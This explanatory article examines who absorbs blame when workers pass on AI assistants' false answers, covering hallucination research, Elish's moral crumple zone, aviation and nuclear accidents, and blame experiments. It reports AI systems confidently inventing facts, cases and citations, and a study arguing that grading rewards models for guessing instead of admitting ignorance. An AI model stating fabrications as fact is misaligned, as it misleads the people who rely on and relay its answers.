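# Who absorbs blame when a worker relays an AI assistant's mistake

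## What it means to relay an AI mistake, and who could answer for it

A relayed error is a false output from an AI system that a person, usually at work, passes on to someone else as correct. For example, a helpline worker might read an AI assistant's wrong answer to a caller, or a lawyer might copy a non-existent court case from an assistant into a filing. Often, somebody has already lost money or a case because of the error by the time anyone notices it. At least three parties might answer for that loss: the worker who passed on the error, the firm that gave the worker the assistant, and the company that built its underlying AI model.

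Most such assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write replies to questions. Using them at work is now common. The Israeli lawyer Noa Rubin, in The Jerusalem Post's *The employee relied on AI and made a mistake*, cites a May 2026 survey in which 57% of workers in Israel used AI tools at least once a week. Workers pass much of the output on to other people. Brightmore (2026), in *Who is responsible for AI mistakes?*, cites an Australian survey in which a third of AI users said they used it for tasks such as reports, translations, research and answers to customers.

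The definition covers only answers that the worker relays "as correct". A worker who tells a caller "our system suggests yes, but I haven't checked" has passed on the doubt along with the answer, and the caller can decide what to do about it. If the worker leaves out the doubt, the caller hears a plain statement from the firm's own staff and may not know that a machine produced it.

When a chatbot speaks to the customer directly, there is no worker in between to blame for its mistake. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's employees later told Moffatt, correctly, that they could not. The tribunal found negligent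 misrepresentation, which is roughly a careless false statement that someone relies on to their loss. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's misinformation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

An action by an AI agent, such as paying a claim or changing a customer's record, also falls outside the definition if no person reads the result before it takes effect. The boundary is less clear when a worker approves hundreds of AI-drafted replies a day by clicking "send". The worker formally relays each one, but in practice the arrangement is close to an unattended chatbot replying under the worker's name.

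### The helpline example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers.

An insurer runs a telephone helpline and gives its employees an AI assistant that answers questions about its policies. A caller asks whether their policy covers a damaged garden wall. The employee types the question into the assistant, which answers yes, although the policy does not cover garden walls. The employee relays that answer, and the caller spends £4,000 on repairs.

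Suppose that the assistant is wrong in 1 of 200 such answers, and that 1 caller in 4 acts on the answer. The employee could have opened the policy and checked. That takes 4 minutes, and the employee's time costs £18 an hour. (Whether a careful person would have spent those 4 minutes is a question for the law of negligence.)

### What each party controls

The assistant itself cannot be held liable under Australian or English law. Brightmore points out that Australian law allows claims only against people, corporate entities and bodies politic, so nobody can sue an AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how existing English law applies to new technology, issued a draft on AI in January 2026. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the draft assumes that AI has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on legal persons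 under ordinary principles. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes the exercise as a search for the person or company, somewhere in the chain from developer to user, who ought to answer for the harm.

That chain can include data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties, according to the taskforce's final statement as summarised in Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. The word "users" is too broad for relayed errors because it covers both the firm that buys the assistant and the worker who types the question, and they have very different powers.

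The worker decides how to use the time allowed for the task and how to word the answer. On the helpline, the worker chooses whether to open the policy and whether to say "you're covered" or "I think so, let me confirm". The worker cannot influence how often the assistant errs and usually cannot see why it gave a particular answer. Burges Salmon notes that the taskforce's definition of AI includes these limits, mentioning opaque reasoning and the user's limited ability to control the output.

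The deploying firm, usually the employer, is the organisation that gives the worker the assistant or lets the worker use one. It picks the tool, chooses which documents the tool can search, decides whether to train staff, and sets their targets. A tight target for call length can leave workers no time for a 4-minute check.

Many firms seem to have made little use of this control. In the Australian survey, two thirds of the people who used AI at work did not know whether their employer had a policy on it, and one employee in ten said their boss did not know they used it. This was a media survey and only measured workers' awareness, but a policy they have never heard of will not change how they check AI output. Rubin describes a similar gap in Israel, where most workplaces lack a uniform policy. Even at Microsoft, which requires staff to take training that covers the safe use of generative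 AI, the guidelines leave open who is responsible when an output is wrong. Rubin doubts that responsibility can stay with the employee alone, since employers benefit from the gain in productivity, but this is a forecast because the question is not yet explicitly settled in Israeli law.

The model provider builds the AI model and sells access to it. It controls the warnings that come with the product and, at least in large part, the model's error rate. It also drafts contracts. Clyde & Co gives the example of a developer that seeks to exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment and makes the customer responsible for testing. HSF Kramer reports the taskforce's view that such contracts will be the most important framework in many commercial situations, and that cases needing a negligence analysis may be rare. This seems right for a dispute between the insurer and the model provider.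 It fits less well for the caller, who has a contract with the insurer but none with the model provider or the employee. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* quotes Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, as saying that lawyers and other users had worried since 2022 about whether and when model developers might be liable.

The person harmed, here the caller, controls very little. They can ask for the answer in writing or wait before hiring a builder, but people ring a helpline because they would rather not interpret the policy themselves.

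### Why the assistant was wrong

Models that excel at mathematics and programming still make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate the statistical patterns in a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date did not appear often enough in the training text, the model is likely to produce a plausible date that is wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid statements with sorting an equal mix of valid and false ones. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, less some corrections that are small in cases like birthdays. This gives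 a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage. One insurer's policy terms on garden walls are closer to this kind of fact than to a spelling rule.

Developers use the second stage partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade the results encourages guessing. Most tests used to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so training for high scores favours guessing. Students bluff in exams for the same reason. Unlike the first part of the argument, this second part, about incentives, has no proof, but it leads to the measurable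 prediction that models should often answer when they do not know.

AI assistants do sometimes give a false answer instead of admitting they don't know, some much more often than others. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in November 2026. This does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. If a model got 60 questions in 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 false answers, with the other 16 partial or declined. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models for factual accuracy,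 but an assistant that is mostly right gives workers little practice in spotting its false answers. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at only 4% on the same measure, so a provider can do a good deal to lower the rate.

The insurer's assistant would presumably search the policy documents instead of answering from memory, which helps but does not prevent all errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, 2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, against about 60% without search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering erred 17% to 33% of the time. These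 figures show that a model can have the right document available and still get the answer wrong, but they come from older models and demanding questions, so they are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would misread a household policy.

Errors on everyday questions are often less obvious than an invented court case. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Many of the answers in its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The helpline error could easily be similar, with the assistant giving the terms of last year's policy, or of a more expensive one, instead of the caller's own.

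Testing the assistant beforehand might not reveal this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but on average they got all four prompts right in only 85.8% of families. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved images, so the drop for plain text questions is probably smaller. Still, a manager who asks about garden walls once and gets the right answer has weaker evidence than it seems that the next caller will be told the right thing.

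### Blame, liability and final cost

When the caller finds out that the insurer will not pay for the wall, the obvious person to blame is the employee who said yes on the phone. Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong, whether or not the law makes them pay. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may fall on someone else. The insurer could have to compensate the caller even if every manager there behaved sensibly. The final cost is the loss that stays with a party after every claim, refund, insurance payment and dismissal. If the insurer repays the caller's £4,000, recovers some of it from the model provider and then dismisses the employee, the insurer was liable, but part of the final cost is the employee's lost wages.

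Damages are only one possible consequence. Courts can also impose sanctions, most visibly for fabricated citations, and UNC Law Library reports 1,058 US cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026. Professional regulators can impose penalties too. Brightmore describes a solicitor in the Australian state of Victoria who gave a court an unchecked, AI-generated list of case law and lost the right to practise as a principal lawyer or handle clients' trust money for two years. Firms can lose both money and reputation. The consultancy Deloitte submitted a report containing AI hallucinations and, by Brightmore's account, lost almost 100,000 Australian dollars and suffered considerable public embarrassment.

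The most likely consequence for the worker is probably losing their job, which can happen without a court case. A paralegal in South Australia used AI to write submissions that nobody checked before they reached the court. The errors harmed the solicitor and the barrister in the case, and her employer dismissed her. In another of Brightmore's examples, a coder with little AI experience used AI to meet a deadline, and the code failed in production. Someone in upper management had merged the code, but the company fired the coder. That at least suggests what scholars call a moral crumple zone, in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

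## The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish borrowed the term for people who work with automated systems. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which responsibility falls on "a human actor who had limited control" over what the system did. The human takes the blame and the technology appears sound, the reverse of a car protecting its passengers. This can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

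Elish first posted a version of the paper in April 2016, well before office workers had chatbots. Its examples are a reactor, an airliner and self-driving cars.

### Autopilots in court

Elish developed the idea from earlier research on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots with Tim Hwang, a colleague at the American research institute Data & Society. Autopilots could already do much of the flying in 1947, when a US military plane crossed the Atlantic on a pre-set program while most of the crew played cards and read books. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) found that liability mostly did not move towards the companies that designed these machines, even though the machines did so much of the flying.

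US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Courts have upheld this whether the pilot used the autopilot, misused it, left it off or acted on faulty information from it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the crash on the pilot for failing to switch on the autopilot and misusing other instruments. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiffs argued that the crew had knocked an unguarded switch, but their claim against the autopilot's manufacturer failed because the manual had warned that this could happen.

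Pilots took the blame, but Elish and Hwang note that the defendant in the early cases was typically the airline. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction threw the plane into a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger. A California appeals court held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Manufacturers occasionally lost when someone could show that the autopilot had malfunctioned, but a crash tends to destroy that evidence. An AI error relayed by a worker is easier to reconstruct than an autopilot malfunction, provided the deploying firm logs what the assistant wrote.

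### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water in one of the cooling circuits. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve then opened, both as designed, but the valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

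The operators saw many alarms, but no gauge directly showed the amount of cooling water. They had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. This was a serious mistake, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish looks further back, to the plant's managers, who knew that the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks but kept the reactor running. They also had workers cut corners on valve tests to save money.

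Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected because it could not work without them. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, in a mode without the usual protection against stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up.

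These pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. They were above 30,000 feet, and the remedy, lowering the nose, was simple. But the instruments made it hard to recognize. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks were not linked, and at one point one pilot pushed while the other pulled, without either knowing. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

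The French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American coverage focused on the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Certification also helps explain why the pilots were blamed. A regulator certifies an autopilot as sound if the pilot has a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. US guidance allows three seconds in cruise. By this kind of standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction, which, as Elish points out, left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Similarly, when a model provider's terms tell users to verify every answer, a model that invents a fact is working as described, and the only failure left is the worker's failure to check.

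### The argument in premises

Elish does not set the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. The human had only limited control over what went wrong.
2. The human got more blame than that amount of control warranted.
3. This shielded the technology, and the people and firms behind it.
4. So the blame was misallocated, and part of it belonged to someone else.

**Did the human have limited control?** A worker who relays an AI assistant's mistake has almost no control over whether the assistant gives a false answer, but may have a great deal over whether that answer reaches anyone else. Pilots and reactor operators can't so easily separate a machine's error from its effects, because the plane or reactor keeps running while they think, whereas an assistant's answer does no harm until somebody passes it on.

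Elish's moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on a person who had little control over the error, is very hard to apply to lawyers. A lawyer who gets a citation from an assistant has the training to look it up, can do so in minutes, and signs the filing. If the cited case does not exist, a search will normally show that. It is difficult to see what further control the lawyer would need.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example limits helpline calls to six minutes. Opening the policy takes four, which leaves the worker two minutes to understand the caller's question and answer it. The worker could ignore the limit, but the insurer can discipline anyone who keeps breaking it. In this case, the insurer has most of the control over the call that the lawyer has over a filing.

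People who supervise a mostly reliable machine become worse at noticing its errors, so Elish could reply that even the lawyer has less control than it seems. This is a good argument for a pilot, who has to stay alert for hours, but it is weaker for citations because a lawyer can routinely look up every one without first suspecting an error.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Because of a software error, the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Patients' reports of pain were the only sign technicians had that something was wrong. The blame went to the machine and its manufacturer, and the New York Times called the cause a "Computer Mistake".

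A helpline worker looking at a wrong answer about a garden wall sees about as little as those technicians did. But the worker could in principle have opened a policy document, which is probably enough for a manager to say that they should have. If so, someone with a little control that is impractical to use can be blamed more than someone with none.

**Was the blame out of proportion?** Much of Elish's evidence here comes from headlines, and the official investigations were more balanced. Elish and Hwang add that US investigators named crew error as the cause of most accidents involving US carriers between 1978 and 1990. A 1994 government study of those accidents acknowledged that they typically also had mechanical, environmental and other human causes. But the blame is disproportionate only if it exceeds what the pilots deserved, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Experiments that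 ask people to divide blame between a human and an AI at least hold the facts fixed.

In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Days later, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and how the car's automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the crash, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver had been looking down, possibly at a streamed TV programme, and was not blameless. But the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges. That difference looks disproportionate even if the driver deserved punishment.

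Blaming human operators may have protected autopilots from blame. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against the manufacturers. But that would also be true if autopilots rarely caused crashes, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. At Three Mile Island, blaming the operators seems to have done little to protect the technology. They took much of the blame, but this did not persuade the public that reactors were safe, and the accident, Elish writes, "profoundly shaped" the American nuclear industry.

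To conclude that the blame was misallocated, we must also assume that blame should match control. That is plausible if the question is what someone deserves. But people also use blame to make others more careful, and for that purpose it could make sense to put extra blame on whoever is best placed to catch an error, even if most of the fault lies elsewhere. Elish does not deny that humans should answer for accidents, since machines cannot, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's.

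Researchers in systems safety, the engineering study of how whole systems fail, would put less weight on how blame is divided. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents often have no single root cause and can happen even when every component works to specification. They recommend assuming that operators acted in good faith on the information they had, and they criticise current AI safety methods for pushing responsibility onto front-line developers and users. On this view, firing the helpline worker achieves little if the next one has the same six minutes. Blaming only the model provider would be just as mistaken, because a better model would still make some errors and the worker would still have no time to find them.

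### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and liability sinks

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing a person to blame in order to protect themselves, as scapegoating usually involves. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish writes that the term "isn't just about scapegoating" because automated systems deflect responsibility systematically. The rule that makes the pilot responsible and the certificate that defines the autopilot as sound were in place long before any particular crash. The person blamed may also have made a real mistake, as the pilots of Flight 447 did.

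Outsiders can find it hard to tell a scapegoat from a moral crumple zone. The coder who lost their job over AI-written code that someone in upper management had merged might have been a scapegoat, if that manager wanted to avoid blame. If the firm traces every fault to whoever wrote the code, the coder was a crumple zone. Replacing the manager would help only in the first case.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human gets the blame anyway. Elish presents the concept as a description of who absorbs responsibility when gaps arise, not an explanation of why they arise. One can also accept crumple zones without believing in gaps. At Three Mile Island,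 for example, the managers who kept the reactor running were responsible in the ordinary sense.

"Liability sink" is a narrower, legal term. Tom Lawton and colleagues used it in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) to describe doctors who act on an AI system's recommendation and could be legally liable for its errors, although they had no say in how the developer built it. A doctor could be a liability sink without facing public criticism, for example if an insurer quietly settled the claim, and a worker can be in a moral crumple zone without being sued. Blame without a lawsuit is probably more common for relayed errors, because suing a helpline worker is rarely worth the trouble but dismissing one is easy.

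### Three cases outside the courts

If Elish is right, most of the blame for a relayed error should fall on the person closest to the AI tool, and little on the tool or its maker. Three recent cases provide a rough test.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, 10 of which did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with an AI tool for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that the failure to check was "on me 100 percent". King Features stopped working with him almost at once, and the Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section.

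The case fits the moral crumple zone's prediction about who gets blamed, but not its premise that the person blamed had limited control. Looking up 15 titles takes a few minutes, and Buscaglia did not claim otherwise. The better complaint on Buscaglia's behalf is that the companies that sold and printed the list could have checked the titles just as easily. Buscaglia, a freelancer, lost the work, while the newspapers suffered some embarrassment.

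Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian government on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report was published in July 2025 under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to a partial refund. The refund of almost 100,000 dollars, which is the loss Brightmore mentions, was less than a quarter of the fee.

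In this case the public blame and the visible cost went to Deloitte, which is unsurprising because the government's contract was with the firm and the report carried its name. Deloitte said only that it had resolved the matter with the client, so it is unclear whether the people who wrote the report lost a bonus, a promotion or a job over it.

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. The police later gave the group a written report that mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.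 The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report.

Guildford later admitted the Copilot error and apologised. The home secretary told Parliament that she had lost confidence in him as chief constable, and he retired on 16 January 2026, citing a "political and media frenzy" in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The force paid him £57,800 for loss of office, Wood (2026) reported in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away*. The police commissioner's office described this as three months' pay in lieu of notice plus any outstanding leave. Three months of his £220,000 salary is £55,000, so nearly all of the payment was notice pay.

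Copilot's mistake only partly explains why Guildford lost the job. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies and traces only one, the invented match, to AI. Most of the others overstated what Maccabi fans had done in Amsterdam in 2024. The advice to exclude the fans also came eight days before the report with the invented match, although the group had meant to use that report to reconsider the question. LBC reported that a parliamentary committee criticised the force for failing to carry out "even basic due diligence". Guildford's denial that anyone had used AI probably did more damage than the Copilot search.

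The blame also spread to people below the top. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC sees an indication of possible gross misconduct by the staff member, by Guildford and by a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the briefing. It has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

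Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. A staff member who runs a search can reasonably expect someone to validate the result before it goes to an outside body. If the staff member is punished more severely than the people who ran that process, the case will look much more like Elish's than it did in January.

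### Where the cost went

The Deloitte and West Midlands cases are evidence against the simple version of the thesis, that the nearest human always takes the blame. In both, most of the visible consequences fell higher up, on a firm and a chief constable. Elish partly anticipates this, suggesting that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after an accident becomes public, and that the Therac-25 technicians may have escaped blame because months of inquiry came before the headlines. The timing fits here too. King Features dropped Buscaglia within days, whereas Deloitte's refund and Guildford's retirement followed weeks or months of questions about who had checked what. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a freelancer is also much easier to drop than a consultancy with a government contract.

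The prediction that the technology escapes blame has held up better. The maker of the AI tool faced no publicly known consequences in any of the three cases. The closest thing to a consequence was West Midlands Police's later decision to bar AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Instead of a general ban, the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, which leaves the police responsible for catching the errors.

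This isn't necessarily unfair to the police. A perfect search tool would have removed only one of Cooke's eight inaccuracies, and a competent check would probably have removed most of them. Still, it suggests a modified thesis for relayed errors, that blame goes to whoever vouched for the answer, whether a worker, a manager or a whole firm, and tends not to reach the model provider.

All three cases also became news, which may have helped move the blame upward. Journalists, an academic and members of Parliament asked who had approved the documents. Nobody outside the insurer is likely to ask that about one wrong answer on a helpline. The paralegal and the coder lost their jobs over AI errors, and no parliamentary committee examined their managers' part in those errors. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form around publicised accidents, but for relayed errors they may be at least as common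 without publicity.

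## Whom people blame when a human and an AI err together

Experimenters can test whether people blame a worker differently when the worker's partner is an AI system instead of a colleague. They describe the same mistake to two groups of people, change only who the partner was, and compare how much blame each group gives the worker. The Birmingham and Chicago cases don't allow this comparison because nobody can rerun them with a human researcher in place of the AI tool.

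### The loan officer's share

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about a bank team that processes loans. In each, a human works with a partner, who is either another human or an AI system. An internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake, but not which member made it. Participants then use sliders to divide the responsibility, from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the first human).

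| Whom participants judged | The team's mistake | Participants | Human's share with a colleague | Human's share with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 302 | 40.81 | 47.81 |
| Another employee | Falsified customers' finances | 602, with the next row | 51.42 | 64.59 |
| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | | 53.83 | 64.96 |
| Themselves | Loans beyond customers' means | 296 | 48.49 | 58.85 |
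| Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 601, with the next row | 55.08 | 64.10 |
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | | 45.30 | 55.64 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper's summary table gives 65.59 instead of 64.59, but only 64.59 fits its regression.)

Having an AI partner raised the human's share of the blame in every experiment, by 7 points in the first and by 9 to 13 in the others. The increase was similar for serious and trivial mistakes. People blamed themselves less than they blamed a stranger, but having an AI partner raised both shares by about the same amount. This is surprising, because people who want to protect themselves could easily blame the software.

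Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived autonomy, or how freely each team member seems to make its own choices. An AI system works within limits that people set, so participants may assume that any real decision was the human's. The 602 people in the second experiment rated the human's autonomy, relative to the partner's, higher when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. These ratings statistically account for 5.33 of the 12.15 points that the AI partner added on average. Neither ratings of the partner's mind, such as whether it could tell right from wrong, nor threats to participants' self-worth explained the gap.

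The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have called the employee autonomous to be consistent. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting data. Four results in the same direction are unlikely to be a fluke, but all four come from short stories about a bank.

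It is harder to say whether people blamed the human too much. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer because nothing in the story pointed to either member of the team. That standard makes sense for two human colleagues, but not if software cannot be morally responsible for anything. In that case, the main problem is that the sliders gave participants no way to blame the bank for pairing the employee with that system, or the company that built it.

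### Workers with no real choice

If perceived autonomy drives the result, people should assign less responsibility to a worker who can do little except follow the AI. The bank experiments did not vary how much freedom the worker had. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) did, but it measured how responsible participants felt, not how responsible an observer would hold them.

In this preregistered study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and an AI system greyed out some that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

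People with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants could also reject every action, but few did, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI's responsibility, but the results section shows a significant difference, so the finding about the AI is unclear.

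The helpline employee with a six-minute limit is in much the same position as the person with one available action. The employee might well feel that the wrong answer wasn't their fault, but observers don't seem to make the same allowance.

### Fumble bias

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), the law scholar Joseph Avery tested Elish's thesis on people who could serve on an American jury. Avery found that when a machine hands a task over to a human and harm follows, people put most of the fault on the human, even if the handover left that person badly placed to prevent it. Avery calls this "fumble bias".

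In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 reports of accidents in which a semi-autonomous car had told its driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.53. Avery then replaced "the AI" with "the developers of the AI" for 30 other people and with "the company that created the AI" for 30 more. The averages were 12.45 and 15.36, so naming the developers or the company shifted little blame away from the driver.

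Some of that blame may have been fair, because in some of the reports the driver had held the wheel for half an hour or more before the crash. There was also no comparison with cases where one human handed control to another.

Avery's experiment on bail did include that comparison, and its scenario is much closer to a relayed error. A judge receives a bail recommendation of $40,000 for a Black defendant in a case where $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The judge adopts the figure, and the man stays in jail until the charges are dropped. Auditors later suspect racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the recommendation came from an AI system with an excellent record, and the other half read that it came from a human expert with the same record. All participants read that the judge had final responsibility but that judges in this court rarely departed from the recommendations.

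On a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.58 with the AI and 46.78 with the human expert, the latter statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The AI adviser therefore shifted the average about nine points toward the judge, similar to the AI partner's effect for the bank employee.

Unlike the bank study, Avery explains fault by perceived moral capacity. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and those rated higher tended to get more fault. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about a similar quality and found that it did not explain the gap in their study. Neither study manipulated the supposed cause, so the disagreement remains open.

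The bias may be easy to correct. In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research showing that people who take over from a machine tend to perform badly. Their average was 49.43, against 38.28 for the other half. The text stated explicitly that such handovers set the human up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested. But a lawyer defending the judge would make much the same argument, and the other side's lawyer would contest it.

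### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

These experiments let people blame the AI, but in court its share of the fault has to go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that share in a preregistered experiment with 199 American mock jurors, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The jurors learned a simplified legal test of fault, then each read two of four stories and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the person who used an AI system, the company that built and ran it, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

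In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so more often when the AI company had contributed to the harm. In one such story, an author emails an unpublished novel to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company trains the system on users' uploads, other users extract long passages of the novel, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal.

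One participant, labelled P033, divided the fault for the leaked novel like this:

| | First answer | If the company takes the AI's share | If everyone's share grows in proportion | P033's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (the author) | 10% | 10% | 11.8% | 25% |
| AI company | 40% | 55% | 47.1% | 30% |
| User (the editor) | 35% | 35% | 41.2% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | | | |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that the AI's share of blame goes to someone other than the company behind it, and they measure this in two ways. For the absolute measure, they assume that the company should take over the AI's whole 15%. P033 instead added 15 points to the author and 10 to the editor, for 25 points of leakage, and assigned the company less fault than before.

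The proportional measure allows for people who merely scale up their first answer to total 100% again, which here means dividing each original share by 0.85. The author got about 13 points more than the rescaled share and the editor about 4 more, so 17 points leaked. Another participant started with the same four numbers and changed them to 12%, 47% and 41%. That counts as 8 points of absolute leakage but no proportional leakage, because the participant only rescaled the original shares.

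The AI had received some fault in 97 records (a record is one person's answers about one story). Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of them: to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of the 95 records where the researchers could calculate it.

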